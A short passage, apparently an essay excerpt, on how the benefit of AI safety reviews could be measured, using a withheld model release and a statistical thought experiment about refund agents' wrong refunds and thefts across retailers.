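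OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that an internal review can change what a company does. The number of incidents the decision prevented can't be measured, because customers never used the model.

Refund agents would be easier to study than nuclear plants. A retailer with 20 wrong refunds a day could tell within a week or two whether a new check had halved them. Thefts would take longer to study, but if each retailer had one every thousand days on average, a hundred retailers would expect about 37 a year. If joint reviews halved the rate, another hundred retailers that used them would expect about 18, and chance would seldom produce so large a gap. The retailers would also have to report their thefts honestly, which companies are reluctant to do.
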